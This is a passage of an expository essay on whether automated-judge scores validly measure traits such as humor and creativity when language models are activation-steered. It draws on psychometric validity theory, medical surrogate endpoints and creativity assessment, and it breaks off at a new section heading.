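# Measuring Whether Steering Changes a Trait: Validity of Outcome Measures for Creativity, Humor and Other Hard-to-Define Qualities

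## What steering is and how its success is scored

Steering, or activation steering, is a way of changing how a language model writes without retraining it. While the model generates text, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, which shifts the output toward a quality, or trait, such as joking, flattery or formality. Humor, creativity and honesty are hard to define, unlike simple traits such as writing in capital letters.

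Humor can't be counted the way capital letters can, so most studies ask a second language model, called an automated judge, to rate how humorous the steered text is. This rating is the outcome measure, which researchers use to decide whether steering worked. But the rating could rise because the text became funnier or because it picked up typical features of comedy, and researchers can't tell which from the rating alone.

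### Building a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. For each prediction, it passes the text through a stack of layers, about thirty in the small models that most steering studies use. At every layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it, and this running total is called the residual stream.

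Steering began with subtracting one list of activations from another of equal length. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added it to the model's activations while it continued a new prompt. After the words "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

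One pair of words is a noisy guide to a trait, so researchers now average over many responses. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, give the construction in its plainest form:

v = (mean activation over responses with the trait) − (mean activation over responses without it)

Both means come from the same layer and run over all the tokens of the responses. The result, v, is the steering vector. During generation the researcher replaces the activations h at that layer with

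h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. At zero the model behaves as it did before, and a negative value pushes it away from the trait.

The subtraction cancels what the two sets of responses share, such as topics and grammar, and keeps everything that differs between them. If the humorous responses are also chattier and contain more exclamation marks, v reflects those differences as well as any difference in humor.

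### Scoring humor, step by step

The usual procedure follows Persona Vectors, a pipeline that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six traits, including humor, in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The humor vector is built from five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The first pair contrasts an instruction to "use jokes, puns, and playful language" with an instruction to answer seriously and without jokes. Another pair contrasts a stand-up comedian with a professional assistant. Using each of the ten prompts with the same 20 questions gives 200 responses, and the vector is the difference between the humorous and serious halves.

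Some groups filter the responses before computing the vector. Subbiah and colleagues kept a response on the "with" side only if an automated judge rated it above 50 out of 100 for the trait, and on the "without" side only if the rating was below 50. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), whose four traits include humor, also sets a minimum for coherence. In these studies, the judge's ratings affect the vector before the judge scores any steered replies.

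Izawa and colleagues evaluate steering on 20 new questions, again pairing each with all ten system prompts, and average the results over five runs. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1-mini, receives the question, the reply and a rubric, and returns a trait score from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present). The humor rubric lists jokes, puns, wordplay, amusing observations and "a generally playful tone that aims to make the reader smile or laugh". A separate request produces a coherence score, where 0 means the text is not valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means it shows a clear understanding of the question.

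Each score is a weighted average of numbers the judge could print, rather than the single number it does print. The researchers take the judge's 20 most likely tokens, keep those that are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and weight each by its probability. If 80 has a probability of 60 percent and 90 has a probability of 40 percent, the score is 84.

Researchers use the same scores to choose the layer and steering strength. Subbiah and colleagues, who steered for 36 writing styles, tried two layers and whole-number strengths from 1 to 5, with five questions for each combination. They took the combination with the highest mean trait score among those with a mean coherence of at least 75, then tried nearby strengths in steps of 0.1. Their main results use the same judge and the same kind of question, which they describe as a best case. Choosing settings this way favors high scores. In *Persona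 Dosing* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues steer for seven traits, including humor. They use the same coherence minimum of 75, but choose settings on ten questions and test them on ten others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a similar method for honesty and compassion, with the minimum set at 90 percent of an unsteered baseline's coherence.

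Jin and colleagues are unusually explicit in treating the intensity of a trait as "an operational property of generated text under a specified judge". By that definition, steering for humor succeeds whenever the judge's humor score rises, even if no reader finds the text funny.

The coherence floor is there for a reason. Izawa and colleagues print a series of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to a question about recycling household items, with a humorous system prompt switched on and the steering strength rising:

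| Steering strength | Humor score | Coherence score | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | Usable advice with jokes in it |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | Film references crowd out the advice |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | Trails off into fragments |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | Mostly the word "like" |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | Mostly "like", "just" and "no" |

In this one answer, which was picked for display, the text has fallen apart at a strength of 1.5, yet its humor score is within a point of the unsteered version's. Near-gibberish still scores 55.9. Requiring at least 75 on the second score would exclude all four steered answers, but this check only catches broken text. A fluent reply that has the style of comedy without being funny would pass.

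### What rests on the score

Researchers have used scores of this kind to study broadly what steering can and cannot do. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviors in five groups: style cues such as capitalization, stock characters such as pirates and vegans, personality traits, misaligned behaviors such as deception, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer, tried strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 rate each reply for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

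As steering strength increased, the trait score rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest strengths. Peak trait scores were highest for style cues and stock characters and lowest for public figures.

The order depends on whether one uses peak or average scores. Bas and Novak compared average trait scores under steering with those from simply instructing the same model to play the part. Personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering and 87.9 under instruction. Stock characters, which ranked near the top by peak score, averaged only 67.1 under steering, against 88.7 under instruction. Style cues varied widely, with double spacing responding well and capital letters often scoring below the instructed baseline. Public figures ranked last by both peak and average score, averaging 51.4 against 89.1, so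 the contrast between simple style cues and whole identities such as Marie Curie is the more reliable part of the finding.

Bas and Novak explain this result by arguing that a vector can shift a model's disposition but cannot inject the facts that an impression of Marie Curie needs. That is plausible, but the result could also arise because a judge can spot factual errors in a bad impression of Curie, whereas a reply may only need to sound lively to pass as extraverted. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Bas and Novak also warn that their judge may be inflating scores for "exaggerated, caricature-like outputs" at the expense of subtle ones. Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering, against about 88 for instruction, so the steering averages include much text that a coherence floor of 75 would exclude.

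They also did not find a property of the vector that could replace the judge. Across the 50 behaviors, the separation between the positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with the eventual trait score (r = −0.045).

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used judge scores to sort 53 traits into categories in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They categorized each trait by its baseline and its gain. The baseline is the trait's score without steering. The gain is the change in score when the steering strength goes from 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers they tried.

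| Label | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more, with an upward trend in at least one layer |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector |

All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were classified as natural in both models. Hyperbole had the largest gain in each model, at 42.28 and 45.50 points. The second-largest gain in gpt-oss-20b was 39.76 points, for a "creative / playful" trait from a set written for classroom teaching. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such expressive traits move easily because they "produce visible changes in response style". One would expect the same pattern from a judge that responds mainly to visible style.

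The labels are fairly stable when the cut-offs change. Shifting the baseline cut-off by five points changed none of them, and shifting the gain cut-off by five changed the labels of at most ten traits per model. These checks don't test the judge, gpt-oss-20b, which was also one of the two models under audit. Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on text from a third model and saw similar curves, but only for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. They acknowledge that an independent judge would be needed to rule out bias when the model grades its own text.

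Humor gives an odd result in gpt-oss-20b. It is labeled natural, with a gain of −27.40, which taken literally means that adding the humor vector made the model much less humorous. That may be true, but the label could owe as much to the questions and the chosen strength as to the model itself. Zeng and colleagues' example question for humor is "Tell me a joke", and a model that complies will start near the top of the scale even if its ordinary conversation isn't funny. A strength of 2.5 may also lie beyond the peak that Bas and Novak describe, and the formula for the gain contains no coherence floor.

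### Two replies about a cactus

Suppose someone asks how often to water a cactus, and a model gives one of two replies (both invented here).

> Every two or three weeks. It is one of the few relationships that improves when you forget about it.

> Ooh, get ready to LAUGH!!! Why did the cactus cross the desert? Because you should water it every two or three weeks! Ba-dum-tss! I'm here all week, folks!

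The first reply contains a joke but doesn't announce it. The second has capitals, exclamation marks, a drum roll and a riddle with no punchline. Such features are surface markers, which often accompany a trait but can occur without it. Both replies give the same advice in fluent English, so a coherence score would not distinguish them.

A good judge of humor would score the first reply higher, but a judge that relies on surface markers would favor the second. The humor rubric partly supports that choice, because the second reply does have a playful tone that aims to make the reader laugh. If a vector moved a model from dry factual answers to replies of the second kind, the marker-driven judge would give higher trait scores, coherence would stay above 75, and the experimenter would report that steering made the model funnier.

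This mistake is easy to make under the standard procedure. Researchers derive the humor vector from prompts for jokes, puns and playful language, then score the result with a rubric based on jokes, puns and a playful tone. A vector that captured only the tendency to comply with such prompts could still score well, so a higher trait score doesn't show whether a particular vector captures humor.

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistent a measure is across raters, items or repetitions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists three forms of reliability: similar scores when the same instrument is used on separate occasions, consistent results across alternate wordings, and agreement among several indicators of one trait. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended trait. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes it as whether a test measures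 what it is intended to measure, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies both concepts to automated judges.

An unreliable score is partly noise, which weakens its correlation with everything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* explains that a measure's correlation with any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a humor score with a reliability of 0.64 could correlate with human amusement at 0.8 at most. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. Zeng and colleagues ran their judge with its randomness turned off, so it would give the second cactus reply the same score every time, whether or not that score was accurate.

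## What it takes for a score to measure a trait

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. People who retake an anxiety questionnaire may get almost the same score each time, but nobody can check that score against their true level of anxiety, because it can't be observed directly. Two papers from the 1950s describe what evidence can be used instead, and later theorists mostly build on them or argue with them.

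### A network of predictions

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed qualities that have no accepted measure. They called such a quality a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume is reflected in test performance.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. In their example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against ambition.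 The case for anxiety depends on how well these findings together fit a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call that theory a nomological network, a set of laws that link a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe.

A claim that steering made a model funnier would need a network of predictions too, preferably written down before the experiment. People should smile more often at the steered replies and enjoy them less when the punchlines are removed. A vector that only makes the model chattier should not have these effects. For steering toward values such as kindness or ambition, psychology already has a network, which arranges values in a circle and predicts that neighboring values should rise together. A higher score from an automated judge is one prediction in such a network.

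Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which is the closest thing in their paper to steering. A higher test score after coaching is evidence for the test's validity if coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork. If coaching improves only test-taking, a test that responds to it is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Researchers who pick the layer and steering strength with the highest trait score are coaching the model for one test, so they also need to check something equivalent to schoolwork.

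The paper gives a numerical example for creativity. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a somewhat relevant laboratory puzzle, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36 percent, so that share lies between 36 and 84 percent. This reasoning is harder to apply to humor scores and exclamation marks, because nobody defines humor as independent of exclamation marks and the two go together in ordinary writing. A correlation between them therefore doesn't by itself discredit a judge.

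Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists use the term "construct validity" widely but rarely quantify it with a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes replacing nomological networks with more pragmatic theories. That has some appeal for humor, where theories are loose, but researchers would still need more than one kind of evidence.

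### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observe that every test combines a trait with a method. A questionnaire score depends partly on what the questions are about and partly on how people fill in questionnaires. With a single method, they write, "one has no way of distinguishing trait variance from unwanted method variance". They propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and looking at all the correlations together.

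Suppose a researcher has an automated judge and a panel of readers each rate 200 replies for humor and for enthusiasm. Campbell and Fiske's criteria then become:

1. The judge's humor scores correlate substantially with the readers' humor ratings.
2. That correlation is higher than the one between the judge's humor scores and the readers' enthusiasm ratings.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between the judge's own humor and enthusiasm scores.
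4. With three or more traits, the pattern of correlations among them is similar whichever method produced the ratings.

The first is convergent evidence and the other three are discriminant evidence. Steering studies seldom report the third comparison, although a judge that treats lively text as humorous would fail it.

Campbell and Fiske found that psychological measures often failed as well. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their peers for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. For each trait, the peer ratings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test meant to measure the same trait. The children seem to have rated each classmate on one overall impression rather than on four separate traits.

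One of their cases is the "Sense of Humor" subtest of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. It correlated at 0.30 and 0.31 with two other subtests of social intelligence, but at 0.48 and 0.40 with the comprehension and vocabulary subtests of a mental alertness test. Both the humor and comprehension subtests required reading prose passages, so a high humor score may have reflected little more than reading ability.

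Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Two language models that score the same replies with the same rubric are similar methods. Zeng and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini gave similar curves is therefore closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, since both models could be giving higher scores to replies with exclamation marks. Marsh and colleagues (2026) have extended Campbell and Fiske's approach with newer statistical methods.

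These correlations compare one text with another, but a claim about steering is about a change, so it makes sense to compare changes as well. After steering for humor, readers' and the judge's humor ratings should both rise, and rise more than ratings of enthusiasm do.

### Valid in itself, or valid for a purpose

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgment of how far evidence and theory support "the adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions" based on test scores (quoted in Larroulet Philippi, 2021, *Valid for What?*). This definition shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it, so researchers have to defend their interpretation of the scores. An ordinary trait score may be enough to support a modest interpretation, such as "the steered replies contain more joke-like material." The claim "the model became funnier" needs an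 argument that rules out other reasons for the higher score. A company that plans to release the steered model because users will enjoy it also has to defend the inference that they will.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this had made a simple idea complicated. They hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and researchers should study how the attribute affects the score. For a humor judge, that would mean showing that a better joke gets a higher score because it is better.

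Larroulet Philippi objects that the causal condition is too easy to satisfy if any causal influence is enough. Intelligence has some effect on income, and income affects how often people travel for pleasure, so a survey of leisure travel would count as a valid intelligence test. Borsboom and colleagues could answer that the survey is valid but poor. The opposite reading requires the score to change with every variation in the attribute and with nothing else, which would disqualify almost every instrument in the social sciences. Larroulet Philippi concludes that researchers can't grade an instrument without saying what it is for.

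That conclusion fits automated judges well. A judge could be adequate for sorting human-written jokes but useless for deciding whether steering worked, because the two tasks depend on different properties of the judge.

Recent work on language-model evaluation contains some of the same disagreement. *Measuring what Matters* defines validity much as Borsboom and colleagues do. Jin and colleagues define a trait's intensity by a specified judge, which psychologists would call an operational definition.

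### Two routes from steering to a higher score

Steering can raise a humor score in two ways:

> **Through the trait:** steering → funnier text → higher score
>
> **Through the markers:** steering → more exclamation marks, puns and drum rolls → higher score

A judge's score can combine the effects of the trait and its markers. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people on ordinary text. But people who write jokes also tend to write in the style of jokes, so the trait and its markers usually occur together in ordinary text, and a judge can agree with people by responding to either.

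A small model makes the size of the problem clear. Let T be how funny a text is and M the strength of its surface markers, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary texts. Suppose they correlate at 0.8, and the judge's score is

S = 0.5T + 0.5M

The variance of S is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so its standard deviation is about 0.95. Its covariance with T is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The correlation between S and T is therefore 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95, which would be excellent agreement for a humor judge.

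Suppose a steering vector raises M by two standard deviations and leaves T unchanged. S rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is about 1.05 of its own standard deviations. In ordinary text, passages that score 1 higher on S are on average one standard deviation funnier (the covariance of S and T, 0.9, divided by the variance of S, also 0.9). An experimenter who relied on that relation would report a large gain in funniness when there was none.

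The judge in this example meets the causal condition of Borsboom and colleagues, since funnier text does cause higher scores. But it is not valid for evaluating steering, because steering breaks the correlation between T and M that the judge's accuracy depended on. On ordinary text, even the scores of a judge that measured only markers would correlate with T at 0.8.

Collecting human ratings of steered text helps only if the researcher compares how much steering changes the judge's mean score with how much it changes the readers' mean rating. If steering adds the same amount of M to every reply, the correlation between S and T within the steered replies is still 0.95, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. Pooling equal numbers of steered and unsteered replies lowers it to about 0.84, which many researchers would still find reassuring. But the judge's mean score rises by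 1 while the readers' mean rating stays the same. Anyone who uses a small set of human ratings to correct a judge's errors therefore needs both steered and unsteered replies in that set.

Real judges may not be linear, and nobody has measured these weights. The numbers show only that a steering effect can be completely spurious despite a correlation of 0.95.

Larroulet Philippi, following the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, describes the same failure in a depression questionnaire. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has 17 questions, and some of them are about sleep, since depression often disturbs it. A trial that used the scale could wrongly find that a sleeping pill reduces depression, because the pill would improve patients' sleep even if they stayed just as depressed. The scale might still be good enough to compare depression rates between two regions, since that comparison doesn't involve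 giving anyone sleeping pills.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is an outcome that stands in for the one researchers care about. For example, blood pressure or a heart tracing can stand in for death or heart attack. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), trials that use surrogate endpoints are easier, faster and cheaper because they typically need fewer patients. Automated judges appeal to steering researchers for similar reasons.

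The standard warning against measuring a surrogate instead of the outcome itself is CAST, a randomized trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Encainide and flecainide reduced irregular beats on heart tracings, and doctors prescribed them partly for that reason. Healthy Skepticism recounts that patients on the drugs in the trial were more than twice as likely to die as patients on placebo.

In the two-route model, a score can also rise while the trait declines. If a vector raises markers by two standard deviations and makes the text half a standard deviation less funny, the judge's score still rises by 0.75. Statisticians call the medical version of this the surrogate paradox. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes how it can arise even when the surrogate and the outcome are positively correlated.

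In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice formally defined what a surrogate must do. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The key condition is that the surrogate captures all of the outcome's dependence on treatment, so that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which drug the patient took should add no information about the outcome.

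Researchers could test this for steering by taking steered and unsteered replies with the same judge score and asking readers which are funnier. If the score is a good surrogate, the two sets should be equally funny on average. In the worked example, the steered replies would be one standard deviation less funny on average at any given score, because added markers account for a full point of a steered reply's score.

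*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 checklist, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice. Meeting them doesn't prove that the treatment affects the outcome through the surrogate, since a third factor may influence both. A judge could also pass the matching test for one humor vector and fail it for another that relied on different markers.

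### Whether the vector can settle the matter

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that behavior can't show that a steering vector is the model's own representation of a trait. It offers a proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that the available data can't single out one value for them. If so, an experimenter can't avoid these problems by arguing that a vector computed from the difference between humorous and serious responses is the model's representation of humor, and that adding it must therefore change humor.

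The proof concerns logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to every possible next token. For small steering strengths, one can approximate the steered logits o by a straight line:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ stands for the unsteered logits, and α and v are the steering strength and vector as before. J, the Jacobian, is a table of slopes that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each activation. Suppose there is a direction v₀ that has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

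J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ gives the same output as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ would do equally well, so infinitely many vectors produce the same behavior, and no experiment on the output can pick out one as the true humor direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers are smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. The proof also needs a direction that is inert for every prompt, even though J differs from prompt to prompt. Their evidence that such a direction exists is indirect. Over 200 prompts, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied along only 57 to 63 dimensions out of 4,096, and those of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct along 116 to 139 out of 2,048. But if each prompt supplies one list of activations, 200 prompts can't span more than 200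 dimensions, so most dimensions would look unused in any model. Directions in which activations rarely vary may also affect later layers, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified the connection.

They then tested the idea on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They took each steering vector, added a random vector at right angles to it, and used text classifiers to compare the two versions' outputs on 100 new prompts. By this measure, the perturbed vectors worked nearly as well as the originals. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 they treat as negligible.

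That result is easy to overinterpret. The random vector was added to v rather than substituted for it, so the original steering was still present. The outputs also changed when Venkatesh and Kurapath measured logits, using random vectors of the same length as v. Adding these vectors moved the logits by 85 to 105 percent as much as steering had in Qwen, and by 54 to 84 percent as much in Llama.

They point out that swapping v for a random vector moved the logits more than adding v did, and that the shift from adding v was 0.47 to 0.73 times the shift from the swap. Geometry accounts for much of this difference. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are about 1.41 lengths apart, so the swap is a bigger change than the addition, and the ratio would be about 0.71 even if every direction affected the logits equally. The ratios for Qwen range from 0.67 to 0.73.

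The classifiers gave similar scores to outputs that came from quite different logits, possibly because the classifiers are coarse. When the researchers varied the type of prompt, the difference between original and perturbed vectors reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts. They attributed this to greater variance in the classifiers, but a measure that divides by the standard deviation should normally shrink as variance grows. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart, but their effects differed by only 0.19. That could mean that very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither changed the sentiment classifier's scores much.

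The abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a conference version of the work, adds that researchers can recover a unique vector under further assumptions, such as sparsity or consistency across layers. The longer paper lists sparsity and independence constraints among what it did not test.

The paper's experiments don't fully support its conclusion, but its logical point holds. A vector can raise humor scores without being the model's representation of humor. The ambiguity gets worse when a researcher examines only a judge's scores, because two vectors that earn the same score then look alike, even if only one of them produces jokes.

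### Whether humor is anything beyond what audiences perceive

In the two-route model, funniness is separate from its signs. One could object that this is wrong for humor, because a joke that amuses nobody has no hidden funniness for a test to detect. On this view, steered text is funnier if people find it funnier.

Much of this is right, so T should instead mean the text's tendency to amuse people, which the markers may contribute to. If readers laugh more at a riddle that ends in "ba-dum-tss", the drum roll has made it funnier and the judge was right to give it credit. Whether markers have this effect is an empirical question about readers.

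But the objection treats the audience's judgment as final, and an automated judge is not the audience. Cronbach and Meehl discussed a similar case, psychiatrists' ratings of "compulsive rigidity". They insisted that a psychiatrist's rating is one more fallible sample of the trait, and that the term does not mean the impression a patient makes on psychiatrists. Humor may well be the impression a text makes on people, but a rating from GPT-4.1-mini is still only an estimate of that impression.

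Perceiving humor is also different from being amused. Most people can recognize the second cactus reply as an attempt at comedy without smiling, and if asked how humorous it is, they may rate it highly for effort. Izawa and colleagues' humor rubric encourages the same kind of rating because it gives credit for a playful tone. To address this objection, researchers would need to ask readers whether the reply amused them. They would also need to specify which readers they mean, and whether those readers are seeing their first such reply or their fiftieth.

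The objection makes the standard stricter in one respect. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a measure can come to be trusted over the criterion that first justified it. People originally trusted thermometers because they agreed with the sense of touch. They now trust thermometers over touch because thermometers gave more regular results and a theory of heat explained why. If humor consists in amusing people, a judge might predict the average reader's reaction better than any single reader does, but it could never show that readers in general were wrong.

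The objection doesn't apply to every trait that researchers steer. For example, a reply can seem honest to every reader and still be a lie. Creativity is an intermediate case, because a reader may find a poem original only because they have never seen the poem it copies.

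## How psychologists measure creativity and humor in people

Psychologists have studied which people are better placed to judge creativity, and they have also built creativity tests that need few judges or none. These tests have known weaknesses, several of which get worse when the test-taker is a language model.

### Originality and effectiveness

Most researchers define creativity as originality plus effectiveness. *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (Runco and Jaeger, 2012) gives this definition and traces it to the psychologist Morris Stein in 1953. An original idea is new or unusual, and an effective one works for the task at hand. For example, using a brick as a doorstop is effective but unoriginal, while using it as a replacement moon is original but wouldn't work. Grinding it into red pigment for paint is arguably both original and effective.

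Because the definition requires both qualities, it matters how a researcher combines them. Suppose raters score the three uses from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

| Use for a brick | Originality | Effectiveness | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Moon | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pigment | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An ordinary average of originality and effectiveness gives nonsense the same score as the doorstop. The geometric mean, the square root of originality times effectiveness, gives zero to any idea that completely lacks either quality. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argues for a third requirement, modeled on the patent examiner's rule that an invention must not be obvious.

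Effectiveness is easy to neglect in work on language models. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight creativity tasks for these models, scores quality separately from novelty because random words would otherwise look very creative. Strong steering can produce text close to random words, as in the recycling answers that degenerated into "like" and "just", so a measure of novelty alone could keep rising as the text became less coherent.

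### Letting suitable judges decide

The definition leaves open who decides whether something is original or effective. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile answered with the consensual assessment technique, under which a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, describe the procedure:

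1. Participants all do the same open-ended task, such as making a paper collage or finishing a haiku from a given first line.
2. The researcher recruits judges who know the domain, typically about ten for collages.
3. Each judge works alone, without training and without a definition of creativity.
4. The judges rate the products against one another, not against great works of art, and each judge sees them in a different random order.
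5. When the task is new, judges also rate technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether "creative" just means "well made" or "I like it".
6. If the judges agree well enough, the researcher averages their ratings.

Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.70 or more at the last step. Amabile originally calculated it as

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

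where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two of them. The formula rewards large panels, since individual quirks cancel out in an average.

Giving an automated judge a rubric skips the third step, because a rubric is the kind of definition that Amabile wanted researchers to withhold from judges.

Hennessey and colleagues hold that, in this method, agreement among suitable judges is validity by definition. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, argue that the method is valid only because its judges are experts. They point out that nonexperts might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium, but their consensus would mean little.

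*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the choice of judges affects creativity ratings. In the study, 205 college students had ten minutes to write a science-fiction haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. The student raters gave a mean score of 4.47, compared with 3.09 from the poets. The two groups' average ratings of each poem correlated at only 0.22.

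Both panels looked reliable, at 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students, but there were ten times as many students. The formula implies that average agreement was about 0.33 between two poets and about 0.12 between two students. A random group of ten students would reach only 0.58. Eighteen would be enough to pass 0.70, and a researcher who had recruited only students would have had no sign that poets judged the poems differently.

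Even if both panels had been perfectly consistent, the estimated correlation between their ratings would be only about 0.25, so noise doesn't explain the gap. This estimate comes from dividing the observed correlation, 0.22, by the square root of the product of the two panels' reliabilities. The students shared a view of what made a poem creative, but it had little to do with the poets' view.

The result differed for short stories, where expert and student ratings correlated at 0.71, although random groups of ten students agreed with one another slightly less than they had on the poems (0.53). Kaufman and Baer suggest that the gap between experts and novices depends on the kind of expertise a domain requires. The results for stories and poems fit this explanation, since most students have read many stories and few have read any science-fiction haiku, but two domains are too few to establish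 it.

In other comparisons, too, agreement depends on who the judges are. Kaufman and Baer describe a study of children's musical compositions in which music teachers agreed with music theorists, and second-graders agreed with seventh-graders, but the children's ratings were unrelated to the adults'. The three composers on the panel did not even agree with each other. In Amabile's early work with collages by 22 girls, artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' and at 0.44 with psychologists'. Training can bring nonexperts into agreement with experts. Hennessey and colleagues report that nonexperts who first studied 16 drawings with experts' scores attached then agreed with experts at 0.91 on new drawings. By then, however, they were reproducing the experts' standard rather than judging independently.

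Kaufman and Baer think experts should overrule everyone else on creativity, but they also say that the right judges depend on the purpose, and that the People's Choice Awards may predict ticket sales better than the Academy Awards do. The second point seems more useful for steering. Poets are needed to confirm that a vector makes a model a better poet, whereas the claim that users will find its poems more creative has to be tested with users. At a correlation of 0.22, evidence for one claim is very weak evidence for the other.

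The technique suits steering studies in one respect: it was designed to compare conditions, and steered and unsteered replies are two conditions. Amabile needed to find out whether social conditions, such as the promise of a reward, changed how creatively people worked. Most creativity tests aim to bring out stable differences between people, which could hide the effects she was studying. She therefore chose tasks that need little special skill. Hennessey and colleagues count hundreds of experiments of this kind.

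Judges in such experiments shouldn't know where a product came from. In one of Hennessey's studies, undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. Some judges saw the makers' true ages, some saw the ages reversed, and some saw no ages. Judges who saw ages gave higher ratings, even when the ages were false. Adults' collages labeled as children's received the highest ratings.

### Uses for a brick

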